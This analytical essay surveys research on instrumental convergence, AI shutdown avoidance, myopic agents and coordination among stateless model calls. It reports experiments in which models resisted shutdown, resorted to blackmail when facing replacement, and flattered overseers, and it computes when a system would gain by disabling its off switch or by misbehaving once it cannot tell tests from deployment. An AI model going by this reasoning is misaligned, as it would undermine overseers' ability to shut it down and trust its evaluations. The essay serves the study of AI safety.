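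With a horizon of H steps, counting the present one, working earns 1, because the operator then switches the system off. Disabling the switch earns nothing now and 1 in each later step, or H − 1 in total. The two choices are equal at H = 2, and disabling wins from H = 3. If the system instead counts every future step but discounts it, disabling earns

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

which is more than 1 when γ is above ½. With γ = 0.9, it is 9.

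The reason to acquire resources has the same form. Suppose there is no switch, but the system can spend one step getting a second machine that doubles its output from then on. Working throughout yields H, while getting the machine first yields 2(H − 1), which is again greater when H is at least 3. With discounting over an endless horizon, the threshold is again γ = ½. Both thresholds rise when the gain is smaller or less certain. If an attempt to disable the switch works only one time in ten, it is worthwhile only when H is at least 12, or when γ is above about 0.91.

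The table starts from a ten-step horizon and changes one property at a time.

| System | Working earns | Disabling earns | Reason to disable the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, ten-step horizon, goal | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| Same, without memory | 1 | 9 | Yes, if it can see the switch |
| Same, with a one-step horizon | 1 | 0 | No |
| Same, without a goal | Does not apply | Does not apply | No, but it may disable the switch anyway |

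A system without memory can disable the switch if it is active and work otherwise. It disables the switch on the first call, then sees on the next call that the switch is disabled and works. Because the input shows everything relevant to the choice, a memoryless policy does as well as one with memory, and both thresholds stay the same.

If the system cannot see whether the switch is active, a lack of memory does cost it a lot. It can no longer tell when to stop disabling and start working, so the best it can do is choose at random in every step. If it disables with probability *q*, its expected total is

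(1 − q)(1 + qγ / (1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9, the best *q* is 4/9, which gives about 2.8, much less than 9 but more than the 1 it gets by working. Some chance of disabling gives more than working whenever γ is above ½, so the threshold for discounting is unchanged even here.

A one-step horizon removes the reason to avoid shutdown because everything the system could gain by staying on comes too late to count. It doesn't give the system a reason to leave the switch alone, which in the example comes from the 1 it would lose by not working. If the system could disable the switch and work in the same step, it would earn 1 either way, and chance or a slight habit could decide whether it disables the switch. The step also has to be short enough that a shutdown wouldn't interrupt it. If a step lasts an hour and the operator will switch the system off after ten minutes, the system stands to lose fifty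 minutes of work within the present step, so it still has a reason to avoid shutdown.

A system without a goal doesn't compare outcomes, so it has no reason to seek power or avoid shutdown. It may still disable shutdown out of habit. For example, a model trained on the command histories of engineers who turn off automatic shutdown before long jobs may copy that command because it usually comes next. Developers could distinguish this habit from a goal by giving the model a job that ends before the shutdown, since only the habit would then lead it to issue the command.

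### One call with a goal for next year

In these examples, a longer horizon meant more steps of work for the system, but a system can also pursue a distant outcome with a single action. Suppose a user runs a system once and asks it to use £1,000 so that a food bank can hand out as many meals as possible over the next year. The system can send one batch of payments and instructions, and then the user deletes the system. It could spend the money on 500 meals today, or on a scheme that collects unsold food from shops and provides 20 meals a week, which is 1,040 over the year.

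If only this week counts, providing 500 meals is better than the scheme, which provides 20. But if the whole year counts, the scheme is better, and the system also has a reason to protect it. In the same batch of instructions, it could apply for more money, open a second account in case the bank freezes the first, or put the schedule on a server that nobody at the food bank can turn off. Although the system acts once and has no memory, it has much the same instrumental goals as one that runs all year.

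A stateless model with a long-term goal has little reason to avoid its own shutdown, because the call is about to end anyway. It does have a reason to make sure that something carries on the work, which fits Bostrom's remark that software might put little value on any particular copy of itself. A developer who looked only for attempts to keep the model running would miss a server that the model had set up to continue the work.

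A system allowed only one call can't correct mistakes or respond to surprises, so its plan is less likely to succeed. That lowers the value of acquiring resources, but it does not shorten the system's horizon.

### Theorems about most goals

Unlike the off-switch calculation, which concerns a single goal, the instrumental convergence thesis concerns a wide range of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a general result in 2021. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that they found that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation.

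Their setting is a Markov decision process in which each state has a reward. They define the power of a state as

Power(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best policy from state *s*, and E is an average over the reward functions the system might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present reward, which the system can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well a system could do from a given state, averaged over possible goals.

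"Most" also has a technical meaning. A given set of rewards can be assigned to the states in different arrangements. One action tends to be optimal over another if, across all possible arrangements, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. According to one of the theorems, this holds if the first action leads to a part of the environment that contains a copy of the part the second leads to, and the system can reach neither part in any other way. A copy is a set of states that the system can visit as often as the matching states in the original, and at the same times.

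*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates this theorem for 0 ≤ γ < 1 and applies it to shutdown. The shutdown state leads only to itself, so it allows one future, while staying on allows several. This seems to imply that even very short-sighted systems tend to avoid shutdown, which conflicts with the off-switch calculation.

In a small example, a system can either enter the shutdown state and remain there, or walk into a hall and from there into either of two rooms, where it can stay. There are 24 ways to assign four rewards (1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0) to the shutdown state, the hall and the two rooms.

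| Discount factor | Shutdown is better | Staying on is better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| γ slightly above 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| γ close to 1 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

At γ = 0, only the reward of the system's current state counts, and no action can change that reward. Every arrangement is therefore a tie. The theorem still holds, because a tie satisfies "at least as many", but a tie gives the system no reason to avoid shutdown.

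When γ is close to 1, the hall hardly matters, because the system passes through it once and then stays in the better room indefinitely. Shutdown is the best choice only if its reward is higher than those of both rooms, which happens in a third of the arrangements. With nine rooms and ten different rewards for the rooms and the shutdown state, shutdown would be the best choice in a tenth of the arrangements.

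At γ = 0.5, shutdown is the better choice slightly more often than staying on. The hall is the more powerful state at every γ above 0, with an average of 0.95 against 0.69 for shutdown, but the system must spend a step in the hall before it can use that power. The theorem does not cover this case, because entering the hall and then a room is not a copy of being in one state from the start. If the system could also remain in the hall, there would be a copy, and the result would hold at every γ.

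Thorstad's own example has two rooms with entrance states that the system apparently has to leave, so the theorem does not seem to establish shutdown avoidance there at every discount rate. He mentions in a note that Turner and colleagues based their remarks about shutdown on a related result without discounting. They also limit their conjecture about resources to γ close to 1, where they expect optimal policies to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorems and the off-switch calculation therefore both indicate that it is mainly far-sighted systems that have a reason to stay on.

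Turner later extended the work beyond optimal policies to many other decision-making methods that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing some parameters. He also showed that the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking increases with the amount of power at stake.

### What follows for an actual system

Thorstad thinks the theorems are much weaker than the argument for catastrophe requires. Power would help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And agents that do pursue power may not pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity, just as most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

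Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can move freely among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything else, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible system would treat all the sheep-counting states alike. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, which means that the number of states an option leads to is a poor way to predict what a system will do about shutdown.

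Thorstad also objects to the use of rearranged rewards. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values gives a person who would rather rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have become that person. Likewise, a system that accepts shutdown did not necessarily get its values by luck, because training does not produce values at random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad makes the related complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design these systems, although those people will use some judgement.

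This is a good reason not to read "most reward functions" as a probability. It matters less for the off-switch calculation, which starts from the goal of getting work done, a goal developers deliberately give their systems. The bank example is more relevant, since a system may also have the goal of doing what its operator says, and that goal could outweigh the later work.

Whether it does is an empirical question. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, when told to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, refused to infect people with tumours. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model acts when it has a task to finish. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of the models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes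 subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. This is very far from disempowering humanity, but they did it even though they could presumably explain why an operator should be able to turn them off.

### Power without discounting

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on rewards at each step. His agents move through a decision tree of choices and chance events that ends in a final outcome. Each agent has a utility for every outcome and maximizes expected utility. Tarsney draws these utilities at random, with no bias towards any outcome, and asks which branches the agents tend to choose.

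He proposes several definitions of power. In the simplest, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can achieve every probability distribution over outcomes that it could achieve from the other position, and at least one more. An agent with random utilities is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. Staying on is an example of such a position, because the agent can usually do nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcomes as being off, or do something else. Under a stronger definition, the more powerful position lets the agent improve on the other in every direction, and the agent is then almost certain to choose it.

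Tarsney excludes agents that give every outcome the same utility, because such agents in effect have no final goals. The agents he does consider can be stateless. They need no memory, because they compare what lies ahead on each branch and ignore their own past choices, but their utilities depend on where the tree ends. If an agent were myopic, giving the same utility to all outcomes that differed only after the present step, it would gain nothing by staying on for the sake of later choices.

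The main limit he finds is that some options cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ¼, leaving 1/12 for each of the others.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
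| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the single bad outcome, while the other wants the best chance of the single good one. We can't tell which branch gives more useful power without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict what such agents will choose.

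Real choices usually involve trade-offs like this one, so he thinks the tendency towards power may often predict little. The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent's utilities. The result's usefulness therefore depends on whether one expects an AI system ever to have such a chance, or expects many systems and people to keep each other in check.

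An agent can have more power without taking it from anyone. In Tarsney's example, several friends order a pizza together, and each would give in to any other who asked for different toppings, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give in, one agent's power comes partly at the expense of others.

Gallow adds that an agent that values its options may have a reason not to disempower people, because without them it would have fewer agents to interact with. Sharadin (2024) challenges a more basic step in arguments for instrumental convergence, their reliance on the idea that one thing "promotes" a goal. He argues that neither of the two accounts of promotion he considers supports the frightening conclusions.

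### Goals that last one session

An assistant that gets a new goal from each user has no single goal to pursue over the years. In 2025, people on an online forum discussed at length whether that makes it safer, in response to *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a study by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda followed up an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a model works through a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model learns that its next request for a problem will shut down the machine, so it won't be able to submit its answers. They found that the result with Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on the instructions and on when the shutdown came.

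| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task | 100% |

Each version had 1,000 runs. Any action other than making the request counted as a failure to comply, including harmless ones such as submitting answers early, and most failures in the first version were not sabotage. The last result fits the off-switch calculation, because a system whose goal ends with the task has nothing to gain from staying on once the task is complete.

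Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. A commenter disagreed about what mattered, arguing that a model that prevents its own shutdown to finish a maths quiz is already reasoning in the way that makes instrumental convergence dangerous. The commenter saw "approximately the same risk model" even if the model began each session with a different goal and had to rediscover the value of staying on, because nearly every goal would lead it to the same instrumental goals. On this view, the danger would not require a continuing identity or any goal that carries over between sessions.

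One researcher on the study called this a crux. If people can set the goal of each session, they can also add constraints that override it. For example, they could forbid the model from taking any action its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood it, and let it follow the user's request only within that limit. The researcher thought much of the difficulty of alignment is that nobody knows how to give a system specific goals and constraints. If writing them in plain language works, that difficulty becomes much smaller, and better models should understand the instructions better. The researcher's fear was a model with long-term, unbounded goals of its own.

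The commenter seems right that forgetting between sessions does not by itself remove the reason to avoid shutdown. A session whose goal is three steps away has a reason to disable its off switch, and so does the next session, even if its goal is different. But the proposal doesn't depend on forgetting, because it adds an overriding constraint that changes the goal.

If the constraint is a fixed penalty for disabling the switch, a long enough horizon can still make disabling it worthwhile. With a penalty of 5, disabling earns 9 − 5 = 4 over ten steps, which is more than 1. A penalty above 8 is enough for ten steps, but a hundred steps need one above 98. A rule that always takes precedence does not have this problem, as long as the system really treats it that way.

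The evidence that clear instructions stop models from resisting shutdown is mixed. They also eliminated the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but Palisade's own attempts to clarify the prompt did not eliminate it completely. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, the models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. The commenter also doubted that anyone could list every harmful instrumental action in a prompt, and expected the reasoning behind these actions to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

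Another participant pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models still resorted to blackmail when the company in the scenario planned to replace them, although they had no explicit goal and the replacement had the same goals. This looks less like loyalty to a task, and Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

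A comment on the post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that there may be no sharp boundary between these cases, and that resisting shutdown to finish the present task could be a "myopic precursor" of general self-preservation. In the off-switch example, both cases are the same comparison with different values of H. A session with a small task gives the system only a small reason to stay on, but a user can also open a session with a ten-year goal.

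### Whether a system has a reason to keep its goal

Omohundro and Bostrom also expected agents to protect their present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require this. They distinguish means-rationality (choosing suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality.

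Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time. They conclude that giving up the goal was not irrational. They claim only that an AI system could abandon its goals without being irrational in this way, not that AI systems will do so.

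The obvious reply is that Ronya should have judged Tuesday by the goal she had on Monday. By that standard, keeping the goal leads to no missed cakes and giving it up leads to one. A comment quoted in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* expressed this kind of preference as the expected value of

V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

where V₀ is what the agent values at the start and *s* is the state of the world at each later time. The commenter thought developers were likely to build such systems, because people are roughly like this and current AI systems seem to be a bit like it too. An agent that judged each state by the values it had at that time would instead add up V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) and so on.

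Suppose a system makes 10 paperclips a day and could switch to baking cakes after today. Judged by its present goal over ten days, keeping the goal is worth 100 paperclips and switching is worth 10. With a one-day horizon, both are worth 10, so the system has no reason to protect its goal. One critic complained that Southan and colleagues' argument seemed to consider only an extremely myopic AI. The argument doesn't assume a short horizon, but its conclusion does hold for a system that has one.

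Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper thought the dispute was about words. The commenter's example was Gandhi, who wanted to avoid murder and would presumably have refused a pill that made him want to kill. If "having a goal" doesn't include caring about the future in this way, the commenter argued, people can use another word for that kind of caring, and the systems to worry about are those that care about something as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder.

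That seems to be the better side of the argument. The timing problem shows that goal preservation does not follow from means-rationality alone and needs an extra assumption about what an agent values. But that assumption is natural for any system that plans for later outcomes. The timing argument may also prove too much, because a system that is off also has no goals it could fail to achieve. By the same reasoning, a person who wants to finish a house would have no instrumental reason to stay alive long enough to finish it.

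### Short-sighted goals that still do harm

A one-step horizon removed the reason to disable the switch only because disabling it earned no immediate reward. An equally myopic system with another goal can disable every switch it finds. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, for the same reason that all behaviour maximizes some utility function.

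The post illustrates the problem with a button that gives a reward of 1 in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that refuses to press it seems to be giving up reward now to get more later, as a system might if it behaved well in training so that it could pursue something else afterwards. A myopic agent that maximizes reward presses the button. But an agent with the myopic goal "do not press the button" also refuses, so a short horizon does not guarantee the behaviour the developer wanted.

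Calling a system myopic therefore rules out very little unless we also specify which outcomes it values. If it values completed work, for example, a one-step horizon rules out giving up a step of work to disable the switch.

*Open Problems with Myopia* treats the strangest of these goals as unlikely in practice. A system could in theory have the myopic goal of doing well in training and pursue it by behaving exactly as a deceptive system would. That goal is more complicated than most things developers train for, and the post presents training as unlikely to lead to it by steps that each improve performance. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about how training works, not a demonstrated result.

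Approval-seeking is a more realistic worry, because developers train systems to get approval. Suppose an overseer would give an honest report a score of 0.7, and would give 0.9 to a report that flatters the overseer and leaves out a mistake. A system that maximizes only its present score chooses the second. No later reward is involved, so shortening the horizon further cannot help. The post's extreme example is a myopic approval-seeker that alters the overseer's brain chemistry. MONA leaves a similar incentive in place.

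Resources can also be useful immediately. If a step lasts an hour and more computing power would improve the result within that hour, a myopic system has a reason to take computing power from other users. It has no reason to keep that power afterwards, but the other users will still have lost an hour of computing.

Imitating a person might be safer than seeking approval, because a person would usually not do these things. A myopic imitator would also have no reason to make the person's behaviour easier to imitate later. But it has to infer correctly what the person would do. In the post's example, a system sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people acquire paperclips, and starts turning the universe into paperclips. Shortening the system's horizon would not fix this mistake, which comes from its incorrect model of people.

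For approval, the post discusses a partial remedy called decoupling, in which the overseer judges an action from a state of mind that the action cannot affect. Complete decoupling is impossible because the overseer has to learn something about the action to judge it, and anything they learn changes their state of mind. A developer can only limit what the overseer receives. An overseer who sees just a short, dry summary is harder to manipulate, but if they reject whatever they cannot evaluate, the system can only do things with immediate, easily explained benefits.

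## Coordination between calls that share no memory

A call with a one-step horizon has no incentive to give anything up for later calls. The combined behavior of a series of such calls is harder to predict, because they all run the same policy and can therefore act in concert without exchanging messages. For example, if the policy disables an off switch on a certain input, every call that receives that input will disable it, except where the policy's behavior is random.

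Developers sometimes want this kind of coordination. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommendation program that runs on many people's phones, which cannot contact one another during the day. The developer wants to find out what users like. If every phone shows the same article, the developer learns very little, so the best policy has each phone choose at random. Together, the phones then test a range of articles, though none has any information about the others.

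Tewolde and colleagues treat such a family of copies as one agent with imperfect recall, meaning that at some decisions the agent lacks information it had at earlier ones. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an older version of the idea, which they credit to Isbell. In this version, an organisation consists of many people with the same interests, who act at different times on a common set of instructions. A series of stateless calls is much like such an organisation, with the policy as the instructions.

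### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he has to spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He is like a stateless function called twice in a row with the same input.

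If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

If the driver tosses a coin at each exit, his expected payoff is 1.25. His best strategy is to continue with probability p = 2/3, which raises it to 4/3. He cannot be sure of getting home, because that would require different actions at two exits that look the same to him. A counter on the dashboard would let him tell the exits apart and get 4.

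The puzzle arises when he reconsiders his plan at an intersection. Suppose first that he can't randomize, so his plan is to continue. He now considers it equally likely that he is at either intersection, so exiting seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. He wants to change his plan even though his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing new, since he knew he would reach an intersection. But if this reasoning is right, he would have exited at the first intersection, so he must be there now and should continue, which returns him to his original plan and the same argument for exiting.

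Randomizing doesn't remove the difficulty. In nine typical trips with p = 2/3, he reaches the first intersection nine times and the second six times, so at an intersection he should believe with probability 9/15, or 0.6, that it is the first. If he picks a new *p* for this intersection and any later one, he expects

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

This expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to his plan. But a driver who uses p = 1/3 from the start averages only 1.

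The calculation is wrong because it treats the intersections differently. The figure of 0.6 is based on him following the old plan at any earlier intersection, while the new *p* applies to this one and any later one. But he had the same information at the earlier intersection, so any reasoning that leads him to change his plan now would have led him to change it then.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was a paradox. In their view, the driver controls only his present action and should take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. If that behaviour is p = 2/3, his options are worth

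exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continue now: 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

They are equal, so he has no reason to change his plan. He reaches the same result if he assumes that his choice of *p* applies at both intersections, because each *p* is then worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar.

Replying to critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) noted that most of the proposed solutions have the driver exit with probability 1/3, but differ in what they assume he controls. If he assumes that his current choice determines his later choices but not his earlier ones, the only plan he will stick to is exiting with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein saw no compelling reason to rule out this assumption, and wrote that they were still confused about the resolution.

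That may be fair for a person, who can make a resolution at one intersection and keep it at the next. A stateless function can do that only by leaving a note for the later call.

Even if the driver keeps to his plan, he values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 at an intersection. Grove and Halpern, whose work Piccione and Rubinstein discuss, pointed out that once he had set off, he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop. The value rises because averaging over intersections counts trips that reach both intersections twice, and those trips have the better payoffs. Evaluating an AI system by averaging over calls instead of whole tasks similarly gives more weight to tasks that take many calls.

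### When separate calls settle on a poor policy

The two defences of p = 2/3 correspond to two theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes, so when it considers changing its action in one call, it treats the others as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, it also treats its action as evidence about the other calls, because an agent that acts differently now has probably acted differently wherever its situation looked the same.

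Tewolde and colleagues call a policy an equilibrium under causal or evidential decision theory if an agent that follows the theory, with a matching way of judging where it might be, never wants to depart from the policy. The best policy a planner could choose beforehand is always an equilibrium under both theories, but worse policies can be equilibria too. Causal reasoning can leave an agent with a worse policy than evidential reasoning would.

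In a simplified version of one of their examples, two successive calls receive the same input and each can choose left, right or centre. The reward is 5 if the first chooses left and the second chooses right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy is always to choose centre. A causal reasoner sees no benefit in changing, because changing only one call's choice still gives a reward of 0. An evidential reasoner expects the other call to change too, and finds that choosing left or right with equal probability gives an expected reward of 5 × ¼ = 1.25.

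According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), the theories have different equilibria only in problems with absent-mindedness, where the agent can face what looks like the same situation twice in one run. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes this from ordinary forgetfulness, since an absent-minded agent can't even remember whether it has already made a decision. If the application numbers the calls, the agent is no longer absent-minded, even if it has no record of what the earlier calls did.

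Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested several methods on 61 problems. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy could solve only the tiny ones. Methods that improve a policy step by step could handle much larger problems, but they search for causal equilibria, so they may stop at a suboptimal policy like "always choose centre". Regret-matching algorithms, which give more probability to actions that would have done better so far, were the most successful. They were often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, and their policies were at least as good.

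### Tests that look like real use

Some problems in the 2026 study concern safety tests in simulation, which the absent-minded driver can illustrate. The first intersection represents a test and the second represents real use. A system that misbehaves in the test gets 0, because the developer doesn't release it. If it passes and then misbehaves in real use, it gets 4, and if it behaves throughout, it gets 1. When it cannot tell the test from real use, its best policy is to misbehave a third of the time.

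More tests make misbehaviour less attractive. With *n* tests, a system that behaves with probability *p* in each call expects pⁿ(4 − 3p).

| Tests before release | Best probability of behaving in each call | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 8/9 | 1.05 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 1 |

The number of tests needed depends on how much the system could gain by misbehaving. If misbehaving in real use is worth G and behaving is worth 1, it takes at least G − 1 tests to make constant good behaviour the best policy. If G is 100, for example, it takes at least 99 tests.

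Tewolde and colleagues explain that this kind of testing works only if the agent can't distinguish a simulation from the real world and doesn't remember whether it has been in one before. A stateless agent meets the memory condition, but the test must also look like real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, passed emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested.

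### The button

In the driver's problem, the choices at both intersections contribute to a single payoff, so any conflict between them comes from poor reasoning. The calls of a myopic system can have conflicting goals, because each call optimizes only its own reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that adds 1 to the agent's reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next, so an agent's reward depends on its predecessor's choice as well as its own.

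| | Press | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor pressed | −9 | −10 |
| Predecessor refrained | 1 | 0 |

A causal decision-maker treats the predecessor's choice as settled. Pressing is better by 1 in either row, so the agent presses. If all agents reason this way, each gets −9, except the first, which has no predecessor and gets 1.

An agent that reasons from similarity notices that its predecessor ran the same policy on the same input. Either both pressed or both refrained, so the only possible results are −9 and 0, and the agent refrains. The post calls this kind of reasoning superrationality. (At one point it states that such an agent would press the button, but its own payoffs imply the opposite.)

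Refraining can be the better choice even if the agents do not always choose alike. If the predecessor made the same choice with probability *c*, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10*c* and refraining has an expected value of −10(1 − *c*). Refraining is therefore better when *c* is above 0.55, only slightly more than chance. An agent that might be the first in the series, but is sure that any predecessor chose as it does, should refrain if the probability that it had a predecessor is above 10%.

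Each agent cares only about its own episode, though someone watching these agents might conclude that they have a long horizon. The post warns that a myopic model might behave deceptively in training for the same reason, because it expects other copies to do so too.

This kind of cooperation depends partly on agents not knowing what their predecessors chose. If an agent can see from a transcript that its predecessor pressed the button, its own choice is no longer evidence about what the predecessor did. An evidential reasoner then presses too, because −9 is better than −10. So although a transcript would help the driver get home, it would undermine cooperation here.

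Some decision theories would have the agent refrain even then, because they recommend whatever policy would have been best to adopt beforehand. In the post's example, the agent chooses between two buttons. The first ends the run and gives the present agent 1 point, while the second takes 1 point from the present agent and gives 10 to its predecessor. The agent has a reason to press the second button if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether a successor that behaves this way should exist. Otherwise, since the agent already exists, it seems to have nothing to gain from pressing that button.

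### Uncertainty about one's place in the sequence

An agent that considers only what its action causes may also refrain if it doesn't know where it is in the sequence. In another version of the example, pressing the button earns the agent 1 and takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. If the agent has probability *q* of being after that step, pressing is worth 1 − 10*q* to it and refraining is worth 0, so it should refrain when *q* is above 10%.

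Suppose a run has 1,200 steps and the agent can't tell which step it is on. The chance that it is in the last 200 is about 17%, so it refrains. In a run of 1,100 steps, the chance that it is in the last 100 is about 9%, so it presses. The agent doesn't care about anyone else in either case. It refrains in the longer run because it is more likely to be one of the agents that the button harms.

A stateless model is particularly prone to this uncertainty because it keeps no count of its calls. The application can put the step number in the context, which removes the uncertainty if the model treats the number as accurate. But a model may have learned that developers sometimes invent contexts for tests, in which case it might treat the number as unreliable.

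An agent can also be uncertain which of two agents it is. In the post's other example, two players each get 1 if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. If there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, defecting against a cooperator is worth only the average of 2 and −1, or 0.5, so a selfish player cooperates.

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests giving agents a "dumb decision theory" that rules out all of these arguments. Such an agent would always defect against its copies, never be uncertain about where it was, and never turn itself into a different kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory meets several of these conditions, but according to the post, causal agents can be expected to modify themselves because other decision theories would get them more reward. A strictly one-step horizon should remove that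 motive, since the benefits would come later.

The condition that the agent never doubts where it is seems harder to meet. One commenter pointed out that certainty isn't enough, because the agent could be certain that it was in a simulation. The developer would have to instil a specific belief about the agent's origins. The commenter doubted that anyone can control a model's beliefs that precisely, and thought that ensuring the system follows a particular decision theory would be about as hard as aligning it.

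### Selection across episodes

A system can also learn to help its successors without reasoning about them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how this happens when a training process compares whole learners over a longer period than any of them looks ahead. The "shift" in the title is a change a system causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its readers like.

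Their simplest test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 on the next step.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

The agent observes nothing, so it doesn't know which row it is in. Its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. With γ = 0, training should teach it to defect, because defecting always gives ½ more reward on the present step. Ordinary training did this almost every time.

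The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. It judged each learner only by its reward on the last step of the interval. By then, a learner that always cooperated was getting 0 and one that always defected was getting −½, so the procedure copied the cooperator. Each learner still had γ = 0, but large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the intervals were short.

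Supervised learning gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable on the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but reduces the error on the next. Learners often did this under population-based training, but not under ordinary training.

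The longer timescale only partly explained the cooperation, which appeared even when the procedure compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggested that a correlation between successive choices also contributed. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards. Selection can therefore favour the same choice as reasoning from similarity, even though nothing in the system reasons that way.

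To test this, they ran Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, with γ = 0 and no population. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so most of its experience of cooperating came after cooperation and most of its experience of defecting came after defection. That made cooperating look better than it was. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and without those conditions the agent always learned to defect.

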